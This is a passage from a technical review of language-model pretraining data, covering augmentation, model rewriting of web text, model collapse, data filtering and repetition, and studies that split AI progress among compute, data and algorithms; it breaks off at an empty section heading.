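| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Read half the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, read backwards and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

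Random replacement probably beats masking because the model has to work out which words are wrong, while a mask shows where the gap is. Changes that differ too much from ordinary prediction help less. Moving the middle of a passage to the end didn't delay overfitting, and by epoch 40 that model was worse than the baseline. Changes can also interfere with each other. Replacing 15% of the tokens and predicting ahead each helped separately, but together they gave a loss of 3.995, because the replaced tokens corrupted the context that the harder predictions depend on.

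These gains would probably be smaller against a better baseline. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, which is even weaker than usual. When Xu and colleagues added masked copies of each passage to models that already had strong weight decay, the loss fell by only 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain appeared in all five repeated trials at each size, but it was much smaller than the original comparison between diffusion and next-token training suggested.

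In Chen's study, the baseline averaged 41.0% on five benchmark tests and the best combination averaged 42.9%. Guessing would score 40%, so these results are very weak evidence either way.

Some milder methods have smaller drawbacks. Chai and Xiong tried splitting words into tokens differently on each pass, which helped only when they repeated the text heavily. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) mixed next-token and diffusion training in one model. For 16 repetitions or fewer, it recommended a diffusion share of only 1/64, which let the model fill gaps without making it worse at next-token prediction. With scarcer data, the best mixtures used next-token training for roughly 8 to 32 passes over each text and diffusion for the rest.

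Augmentation extracts more from the text by relying on an assumption the researcher supplies, for example that a model can learn the same thing from a sentence with a word missing. This assumption adds a small amount of outside knowledge, and using it repeatedly doesn't add more.

### Rewriting web text

A language model can change a text more drastically than masking does. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rewriting existing pages from having a model write new textbook-style material. Rewriting may turn a badly written page into clear prose, or its contents into questions and answers. Developers now rewrite text on a large scale. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported using or benefiting from rewritten text.

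The DatologyAI team ran experiments with models of 1 billion parameters, each trained for 20 billion tokens. In most experiments, half the tokens were good web text and only the other half varied.

| Other half of the training tokens | Average on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5% |
| Fresh web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the text | 46.2% |
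| Summaries of the text | 46.7% |
| Ordinary web text, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The same good web text, rewritten | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's own mixture of rewriting methods | 50.4% |

Fresh text was only 0.7 points better than repetition, as expected from earlier experiments on second passes, while rewriting the same text was 3.7 points better. No amount of similar web text would be likely to produce that gain at this scale, so the benefit must come mainly from the form of the rewritten text or from the model that wrote it.

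The form of the text also matters. The company found that less than 3% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use and test language models by asking them questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared formats directly by rewriting one set of educational web pages in different ways and training models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text. Training on the original pages alone gave an average score of 11.8 on 12 tests. Rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, as tables 14.8, and as mathematical word problems 15.3. Training on the best unaltered web collection, which came from a different source, gave 13.8.

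But the tests included school mathematics and questions about tables, so part of the gain may come from training on the format of the test. The gain reflects data quality rather than coverage, so it isn't evidence that the model learned more about the world.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by measuring loss on ordinary web text. The experiment again started with 200 million human-written tokens, from 164,000 documents, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each document up to 32 times. With training settings tuned for each number of rewrites, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Training on 1.48 times as much human text would have given the same improvement, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to lower the loss much further.

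The rewritten text came to about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million fresh tokens, so each rewritten token was worth about a fortieth of a fresh one. Counting synthetic tokens as additional human text would badly overstate the supply, for example in a training set that is nearly half synthetic.

Placing all the rewrites of a document next to each other, followed by the original, raised the gain to 1.64 times. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted a short explanation of how each piece led to the next, which reached 1.80 times with fewer generated tokens. These longer documents allowed more passes over the human text before the model overfitted. Unlike plain rewriting, neither method had clearly levelled off at 32 additions per document. The gains also remained when Kim and colleagues combined rewriting with ensembles, so rewriting and ensembles seem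 to extract different things from the text.

Rewriting could also make use of the many web pages that filters throw away. In the DatologyAI experiments, replacing ordinary web pages with rewritten versions raised the average from 45.6% to 48.6%. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the source pages made little difference if the model also trained on good original text. If a developer would otherwise have discarded those pages, rewriting them adds information that originally came from people.

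### What the rewriting model contributes

Llama 3.1 8B comes from a family that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the small model in the 2026 experiment had. When it rewrites a page about volcanoes, it may correct an error or add a fact it learned from other text. The DatologyAI team acknowledges that its continuations may have matched fresh web text because the model drew on its earlier training. Textbooks written from scratch add the most outside information, since nearly everything in them comes from the model.

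Facts added by the rewriting model can't explain much of the gain from rewriting, because a model with 27 billion parameters knows much more than one with 1 billion but didn't produce better results. Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 as the rewriting model. Moving from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the score from 13.8 to 15.3, but the 27-billion-parameter model gave only 14.8. The pattern was similar when they trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, on the rewritten text. A more demanding prompt, which asked for planning before rewriting, did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter rewriting model.

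Kim and colleagues offer two further arguments. The gain was larger for a student five times bigger, although such a student should have less to learn from the teacher. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B improved on a factual task by training on its own rewrites of a small body of text. The second argument is more persuasive because the teacher and student were the same model. In the first, even the larger student was much smaller than Llama and had been trained on a tiny fraction of the text, so it may still have had much to learn from the teacher.

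Qin and colleagues found the opposite trend with scale. The value they fitted for paraphrased tokens, as they had for repeated ones, fell as models and datasets grew. This fits the finding that capable models treat a paraphrase more like a repeat, but it is hard to reconcile with the larger gains for larger students. Those students had only 200 million tokens of human-written text each, though, and a model that overfits badly has more to gain from any variation.

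Rewriting text into a new form therefore seems to help mostly by extracting more from the source and partly by adding knowledge from the model that does the rewriting, though nobody has measured the added part well. A small company that trains on text from a stronger model can catch up by using what that model learned. A leading developer has to use its own models, which learned from much the same web text, so it should expect only the gain from extraction.

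### Model collapse

In model collapse, each new model trains on the last one's output, so errors build up over generations and rare material disappears. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, it can't recover the fact. Common facts survive, so the text gradually becomes more uniform.

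The outcome depends on whether generated data replaces human data or joins it. Take the simplest possible model, which estimates an average from n examples and then generates n new examples around its estimate. If the examples have variance σ², the first estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/n. When each generation sees only the previous generation's output, it adds another σ²/n, so after T generations the error is:

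Tσ²/n

This grows without limit. If each generation instead trains on the original examples and everything generated since, the new errors count for less and less, and the total is:

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

The sum never exceeds 1.65, so keeping the human data bounds the error and prevents collapse in this case. But the generated data doesn't improve on the original n examples, because the error never falls below what those examples alone give.

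Real models can do better than this because one training run doesn't extract everything from the text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size. The new model's loss matched the 3.43 limit for single models of any size and was well below its teacher's. They cite theory that explains this as a hidden form of ensembling, in which the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself. Their later experiments support that explanation, since ensembles of such students levelled off at 3.32, close to the 3.31 for ensembles of ordinary models.

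The 2026 experiments on rewriting support the same conclusion. The best mixtures drew 75% to 90% of their training from the stream that contained rewritten text, and showed no sign of collapse. Every rewrite started from a human document, and the models also trained on the originals 16 to 32 times. A high share of generated text is evidently safe for one generation under those conditions. None of these experiments tested many generations, with each model learning from the previous model's rewrites.

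Collapse is a more realistic danger when developers gather text without knowing who wrote it. They can keep old crawls of the web, so they won't lose human writing from before chatbots became widespread. But they have no such archive for recent events, and if machine-written pages crowd out first-hand reports, rare details could be lost before any crawler finds them. Selection can counteract collapse. In some reinforcement learning, a program checks generated solutions and only correct ones enter the training set, so the check adds information that the model's own text did not contain.

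## Experiments that change the kind of data

Rewriting a web page keeps most of its content. Developers can instead change the content by choosing different pages or by adding code, mathematics or records of software use. Experiments with these changes are the most direct test of the claim that recent gains did not come mainly from more internet text. If a model improves greatly when trained on the same number of tokens of a different kind, the quantity of data cannot explain the improvement.

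### Holding everything but the data fixed

Researchers usually fix the training recipe, which sets the architecture, the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the learning rate. They then train one model on each dataset. Every run takes the same 6ND operations, so any difference between the models comes from the data or from chance.

Training loss is a poor way to compare datasets, because each dataset's loss is measured on its own text and some text is easier to predict. Researchers instead compare models' benchmark scores, or their loss on the same separate text. They can convert a gap in scores into compute by estimating how much more training a model needs on the worse dataset to match the score from the better one. If it needs four times as many operations, the better dataset has a compute multiplier of 4.

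In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this design into a public competition. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, wrote fixed training recipes for models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments of their own. Small models' scores predicted larger models' scores well. Across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

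Although the competition fixes the number of training tokens, at every size it provides a pool of raw text 57 times as large as the training run, so an entrant can throw away 98% of the pool and never repeat a page. At the same ratio, a developer planning a run of 30 trillion tokens would need a pool of about 1,700 trillion, more than three times Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole indexed web. The competition therefore measures how much good selection helps when raw text is abundant, whereas the worry about a data wall is that raw text will run short.

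### What filtering gains

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced two collections that many later experiments use as a baseline. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu is the educational part of FineWeb, selected by a classifier trained to imitate a Llama model's ratings of pages for educational value. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum score of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

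Li and colleagues used a simpler classifier, which scores a page by its words and pairs of words. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. After removing spam and duplicates, they kept the 10% of pages that most resembled those answers and posts. A model trained on those pages averaged 41.0 on 22 tests where guessing scores zero, compared with 35.7 when the classifier's examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping 20% of the pages lowered the score to 38.7.

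DataComp-LM compared its dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with FineWeb-Edu using models of 7 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Dataset | Training tokens | MMLU | Average of 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 26.3% | 38.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 37.3% | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 38.3% | 44.1 |
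| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 50.8% | 48.9 |

DCLM-Baseline did slightly better than FineWeb-Edu with half the tokens, so its multiplier was at least 2 at this scale. Both datasets are selections from the same web crawl. A longer run, on 2.6 trillion tokens that included some code and mathematics, reached 63.7% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but took 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is looser than the first because Meta also used a different recipe.

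Newer datasets have improved on DCLM-Baseline by smaller amounts. *FLUX* (2026) and *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), which describes the Darwin-CC dataset, both tested models with 3 billion parameters. *CuraWeb* (2026) extended its comparison to a trillion tokens, where its lead was still about two points. The three papers used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| New dataset | Training tokens | Average score | DCLM-Baseline, same recipe |
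|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 60 billion | 51.9 | 50.5 |
| CuraWeb | 200 billion | 48.1 | 46.3 |
| Darwin-CC | 500 billion | 44.1 | 42.4 |

A gain of a point or two is still useful. In the FLUX tests, FLUX led DCLM-Baseline by nearly as much as DCLM-Baseline led FineWeb. FLUX also kept 25% more text from each crawl, which matters more than the score to a developer short of good pages. But each team chose its own tests and reported a win for its own dataset, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

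### Better text, or text closer to the test

Microsoft took selection further with its phi models, small models trained largely on heavily filtered web pages and on textbook-like material written by other models. In their comparison, Li and colleagues found that a Phi-3 model with 7 billion parameters scored 69.9% on MMLU, a little above Llama 3 8B, and averaged 57.9 on 53 tests against Llama's 46.3. They had no token count for Phi-3, so the scores do not show how much training the data saved.

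Critics object that such data is tailored to the benchmarks. People who commission textbooks and exercises can target the skills that the tests measure, which may raise scores more than it improves the model's usefulness. The same objection applies less strongly to filtering. The best classifier in *DataComp-LM* favours pages that read like answers to questions, and most benchmarks require answering questions.

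Outright copying does not seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's MMLU score. Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they found in the dataset and trained again, and the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. But their search only catches questions with the same wording. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues, who found that filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. If the classifier simply picked better writing, one would expect both to improve.

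The researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, shows how hard it is to quantify data quality. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that he matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while OpenAI had apparently used about 100 billion. But OpenAI had probably made around ten passes over a small dataset, whereas Karpathy made one pass and chose a better ratio of tokens to parameters. After allowing for these differences, the post guesses that data quality alone saved a factor of 2 to 4 between 2019 and 2024. It also notes that FineWeb-Edu may just be unusually similar to HellaSwag.

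I would not dismiss benchmark gains on these grounds, though.

Developers want models that answer questions well, so text that helps models do this is better for their purpose, even if it is no better written. But a gain on ten multiple-choice tests does not mean the models improved by the same amount at everything.

### Why strict filtering loses in long runs

Strictly filtered text is scarce, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured the effect of repetition on models that learn to match images with captions. They compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the best 10%, chosen by how well each caption fitted its image.

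After training on 128 million examples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on an average of 18 tests, even though its training repeated each pair ten times. This lead shrank with more training, and beyond about 450 million examples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. Longer runs also favored looser filters, with the top 10–20% working best in the shortest runs and the top 40% in the longest.

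Their explanation is that good examples start out more useful but wear out. In their formula the error falls as n^b, where n is the number of examples seen and b is a negative number that is further from zero for better data. After k repeats, b shrinks to

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. A worn-out good example eventually teaches less than a mediocre new one. The crossing point of 35 passes does not carry over to language models, which learn differently and usually make far fewer passes.

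Mohri and colleagues ran the equivalent test on text, using 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and five filters. The strictest, the DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2.1% of the tokens. Small models did better on filtered text however long they trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw pool than on the output of any filter, and a model with a billion parameters reached the lowest loss of all when trained on the raw pool. This is surprising because the researchers measured loss on English text, and less than a third of the pool passed the English filter. Even pages with their words in random order helped the larger models after enough training.

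They also looked for false statements, which ought to do more harm than gibberish. Among pages that matched questions from four MMLU subjects, more than ten supported the right answer for every one that contradicted it.

These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because raw text needs more training to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. In a billion-parameter model, raw text needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues expect raw text to overtake a moderately filtered version at around 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.

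### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of very clean text and 40 trillion tokens of ordinary, loosely filtered text. Suppose also that a clean token is worth two ordinary ones the first time the model sees it, in line with the gap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. For repeats, take the effective-data formula with an R* of 7.8, the value from the Cornell runs. R passes over the clean set are then worth this many trillion ordinary tokens:

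2 × (1 + 7.8 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/7.8)))

With a budget of 4 trillion tokens, four passes over the clean set are worth as much as 7.0 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The repeated clean set and ordinary text are equally good at a budget of about 15 trillion tokens, and ordinary text is better at larger budgets.

A mixture beats both in a long run. The developer should repeat the clean text until another pass over it is worth no more than fresh ordinary text. If a clean token starts out worth q ordinary ones, that happens when q × e^(−(R−1)/R*) = 1, which gives:

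R = 1 + R* ln q

Here R is about 6.4 passes.

| Total training tokens | Clean text only | Ordinary text only | Best mixture | Clean share of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 7.0 | 4 | 7.0 | 100% |
| 16 trillion | 15.3 | 16 | 19.4 | 40% |
| 32 trillion | 17.3 | 32 | 35.4 | 20% |

The middle three columns give the value of each choice in trillions of fresh ordinary tokens. The best number of passes stays the same once the budget is large enough, so the clean share falls as the run gets longer.

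The answer is sensitive to R*. It would be nearly 12 passes with the value published in 2023, 15.4, and three with the lowest fit, 2.9. It also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models on a billion unique tokens for four epochs, a repeated token was worth, on average, 0.81 of a fresh one at 59 million parameters but 0.59 at a billion. The example also assumes that clean text keeps its two-to-one advantage at every scale, which is doubtful given how well large models handle junk text.

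### Why small trials choose the wrong mixture

Developers normally pick a mixture by testing several in short runs. In the example, a developer planning a run of 32 trillion tokens might test mixtures on 2 trillion, a sixteenth as many. Two passes over the clean set would fill a whole trial run, so the developer would conclude that 100% clean text is best, when the right share for the full run is 20%.

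In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed that real trials fail in this way. They mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of WikiText in a trial at a sixteenth of the full length was 85 percentage points higher than in the full run, so it must have been at least 85% in the trial and at most 15% in the full run.

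The remedy is to shrink the clean dataset by the same factor as the run, so that the model sees each clean page as often in the trial as it would in the full run. This cut the error to 10 points, and the method worked about as well when medical abstracts replaced WikiText. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, however, the corrected trial was further off than the ordinary one. A developer could also run two ordinary trials of different lengths and extrapolate from them. This came within 9 points for the largest model but used 19% of the full run's tokens.

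Real datasets have more than two grades of text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, sorted 3.7 trillion deduplicated web tokens into six quality bands and fitted a formula for how much a model learns from any mixture of them:

information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

The sum runs over the bands. M is the number of unique tokens taken from a band, R is the number of times the model trains on them, and f is higher for better bands. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on model size. Each extra pass over the same tokens adds less than the one before, as in the worked example.

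Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted formula predicted the results of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%. They derived their measure of loss from scores on five benchmarks, so the same doubts about fitting the tests apply.

For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the mixture calculated from the formula took half the training tokens from the best 5% of the text and nearly all the rest from the next 15%. In a run as long as the source corpus, the best 5% appears ten times and the next 15% about three times. This mixture beat the four others tested. More repetition did harm in models with 850 million parameters, where a mixture that repeated the best 5% about 16 times started level with one that repeated it about 10 times but finished with a higher loss.

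Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that even the ranking of datasets can change with scale. They trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text, and the best version depended on the size of the run and on whether compute or data was scarce. The rankings in *DataComp-LM* were much more stable, probably because its pool grew in step with the training run and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly varied.

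Ardalani and colleagues also report that changing the data alters both the exponents and the constants of the scaling law. That would contradict Liu and Gore's theory that the text barely affects the data exponent. But some of their fits put the irreducible loss at almost zero, which cannot be right for text that is partly unpredictable, and a wrong value distorts the exponents. The changes in ranking they report are therefore more reliable than the changes in exponents.

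### Adding code, mathematics and tool use

Adding a new type of data can improve coverage, whereas filtering mostly improves quality. With a fixed token budget, the new data replaces other data, so the benefit depends on what it replaces.

Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in several datasets with a blend of Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from a technical forum. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, this raised the average score on the 22 tests by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and by 1.4 points when it was RefinedWeb. With DCLM-Baseline, it lowered the average by 1.2 points. Reputable sources were better than mediocre web pages but worse than the best ones, at least for these tests, which mostly measure language understanding. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone were comparatively weak at code and mathematics.

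Some evidence suggests that training on code helps models with prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code could make up for part of a shortage of natural-language text. But later critics of their work found that code loses its value as training data faster than prose does when a developer repeats it.

The clearest recent results at a realistic scale come from the Russian company Yandex. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Before the main run, the team trained test versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. Switching from an older data mixture to a new one, with more careful selection and augmentation in particular subjects, raised the average score for factual knowledge from 55.3 to 60.1, for mathematics from 68.8 to 72.8 and for programming from 74.7 to 79.2. Scores rose on every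 individual test, so the new data did not visibly weaken other skills. But the team changed many things in the mixture at once, so it is unclear from the scores whether the mathematics data improved programming or the data for each subject improved only that subject.

The same team found that written-out reasoning was not enough to prepare a model to use software tools. Adding records of tool use during pretraining improved results after later training on tool-use tasks. Few ordinary web pages show someone calling a program, reading the output and deciding what to do next, so adding more web pages would be a poor substitute for these records.

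### Crossing old and new methods with old and new data

These experiments all vary the data under one training method, so they cannot show whether better data contributed more than better methods. A proposal from August 2025 was to train models on each combination of 2022 and 2025 methods and data, using the same compute. The four results would show how much each change adds alone and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

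In a larger version, Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025 and tried all 49 combinations at 3 × 10^18 operations, with some runs at up to 10^19. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a full web crawl. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

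By 2025, the newer data had a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipe one of 3.7. The gain from data must come mostly from the kind of text rather than the amount, because a run of 10^19 operations at 20 tokens per parameter needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has around 9 billion. More variety did not always help. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because most of its contents had little to do with the tests.

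The two multipliers overlap more than Patel and Han's summary suggests. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold saving in compute, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data reduced compute by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. If both multipliers are measured from the 2019 combination, the new data reduces compute by a factor of about 4 when added to the new recipe, while the new recipe reduces it by a factor of only about 1.25 when added to the new data. Data contributes more whichever change comes first, but how much more depends on the order. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the effects on scores can add up even if the compute savings don't multiply.

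Scale is the more serious limitation. GPT-4's training took millions of times as much compute as their largest runs. Filtering out low-quality data helps small models most because they have little capacity. Patel and Han also point out that many changes in method were valuable because they made very large runs possible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the published estimates for data selection at a factor of 3 or less and describes them as highly uncertain. The factor of 12 is therefore a poor guide to data's contribution to the best models.

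Yandex's test versions are closer to a realistic size. Each had 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, thousands of times more than Patel and Han's largest runs. The team changed the data first, then the architecture, then settings such as the learning rate.

| Version | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Older data, architecture and settings | 63.0 | |
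| New data | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| New data and architecture | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| New data, architecture and settings | 69.1 | 0.5 |

New data accounts for 64% of the total gain. The order of the changes may have inflated data's share, as it would in Patel and Han's grid, because the team never trained the new architecture on the old data. The test also covers a much shorter period of progress, because it started from a modern model.

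Nobody has published the crossed experiment with a leading developer's own data. The public datasets in Patel and Han's grid are mostly different selections from the same web crawl, so their result shows how much developers could gain by choosing better pages from a finite supply. These datasets leave out the synthetic text and expert-written material that companies have since added.

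## Studies that divide progress among compute, data and algorithms

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of data, but only in models far smaller than the best ones. Other researchers have studied the models that companies released. They collect each model's test scores, release date and estimated training compute, work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress.

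Their estimates of that remainder run from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Forecasters depend heavily on this rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. Uncertainty about the rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer.

### How the accounting works

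The method comes from economics. In the 1950s Robert Solow divided economic growth among labour, capital and a remainder that neither explained. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual and usually attribute it to better technology. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) borrows the term for AI. The study timed people doing consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of different models. Extra training compute accounted for about 56% of the time that newer models saved, and the paper labels the other 44% "algorithmic progress".

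A common version of the formula is:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k sets how much capability a model gains when its training compute grows by a given factor, and b is the part of its capability that compute does not explain. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the old level of capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute, and that factor is the year's algorithmic progress.

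The formula doesn't measure data. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a test score, and a company trains three models of the same design, each with 100 billion parameters.

| Model | Training tokens | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 trillion | Ordinary web pages | 50 |
| B | 2 trillion | Better-chosen web pages | 55 |
| C | 4 trillion | More pages like those in B | 58 |

This method counts the amount of text as compute and its quality as algorithms. Models A and B used the same compute, so B's 5 extra points go into b. Matching that gain with compute alone would take 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much, so a researcher would report 3.2-fold algorithmic progress although the company changed only its text filter. C's 3 extra points are attributed to compute instead of b. Compute is 6ND, so doubling the tokens doubles the compute, and the formula predicts a 3-point gain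 from that alone.

The remainder can include some of the benefit of more web text when the original training data contained repeats. If half of C's tokens had been repeats and the company replaced them with fresh web pages, the compute would stay the same and any gain would go into b.

The same overlap affects published growth rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of progress. It puts annual growth at about fivefold for the training compute of the largest models, two- to sixfold for efficiency, and 2.5-fold for datasets. But the growth in datasets is part of the growth in compute. If models had grown as they did but datasets had not, compute would have risen only about twofold a year.

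### Threefold and sixfold

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a more detailed formula that keeps parameters and tokens apart. They started from the scaling law and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−ht)

The time t is in years, and g and h are the rates of improvement. Most versions leave out the irreducible loss, E, because the data were not sufficient to estimate it precisely. The formula was fitted to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval, 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold reduction each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms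 did.

This assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any given date. But the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods and data, which makes it hard to separate the effects with a statistical fit. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's first author, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls it potentially devastating. With updated data, the interval for the growth rate now runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

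The second large estimate uses test scores instead of loss. Few tests stay useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods or data. They found three suitable families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

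Because k is inside an exponential, small errors in it can greatly change the estimated rate. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold rate, using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold rate, and the full range is from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much. They excluded distilled models because part of such a model's ability comes from compute spent on its teacher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defines a training recipe as algorithms and data together, so its sixfold figure includes better data. On its scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and roughly 0.3 units of that would have happened with no growth in compute. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains also raises the question of whether better data counts as algorithmic progress.

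### When compute seems to explain nearly everything

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measures performance by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

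The study also splits the remainder into progress shared by all developers, advantages specific to one developer, and differences between individual models. Shared progress was a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the other estimates. Compute is the largest factor among the top models mainly because it grew so much faster.

Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute as 6ND, or six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a large share for compute is weak evidence on whether text mattered. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, while the largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion and trained on about 15 trillion. Compute rose 43-fold, with parameters contributing a factor of 5.8 and tokens a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, the extra text accounts for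 more than half of that increase. A large share for compute is therefore compatible with the view that internet data drove the gains.

The 80–90% share credited to compute may also be somewhat too high. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the top grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around 4 × 10^27. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, some of the progress attributed to compute belongs in the remainder.

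The differences between developers suggest that data matters, though not conclusively. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much performance out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Microsoft's phi models are the best-known example of training on textbook-like synthetic text. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and better engineering among the possible causes, but their regression has no variable for any of them.

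### The catch-up estimate

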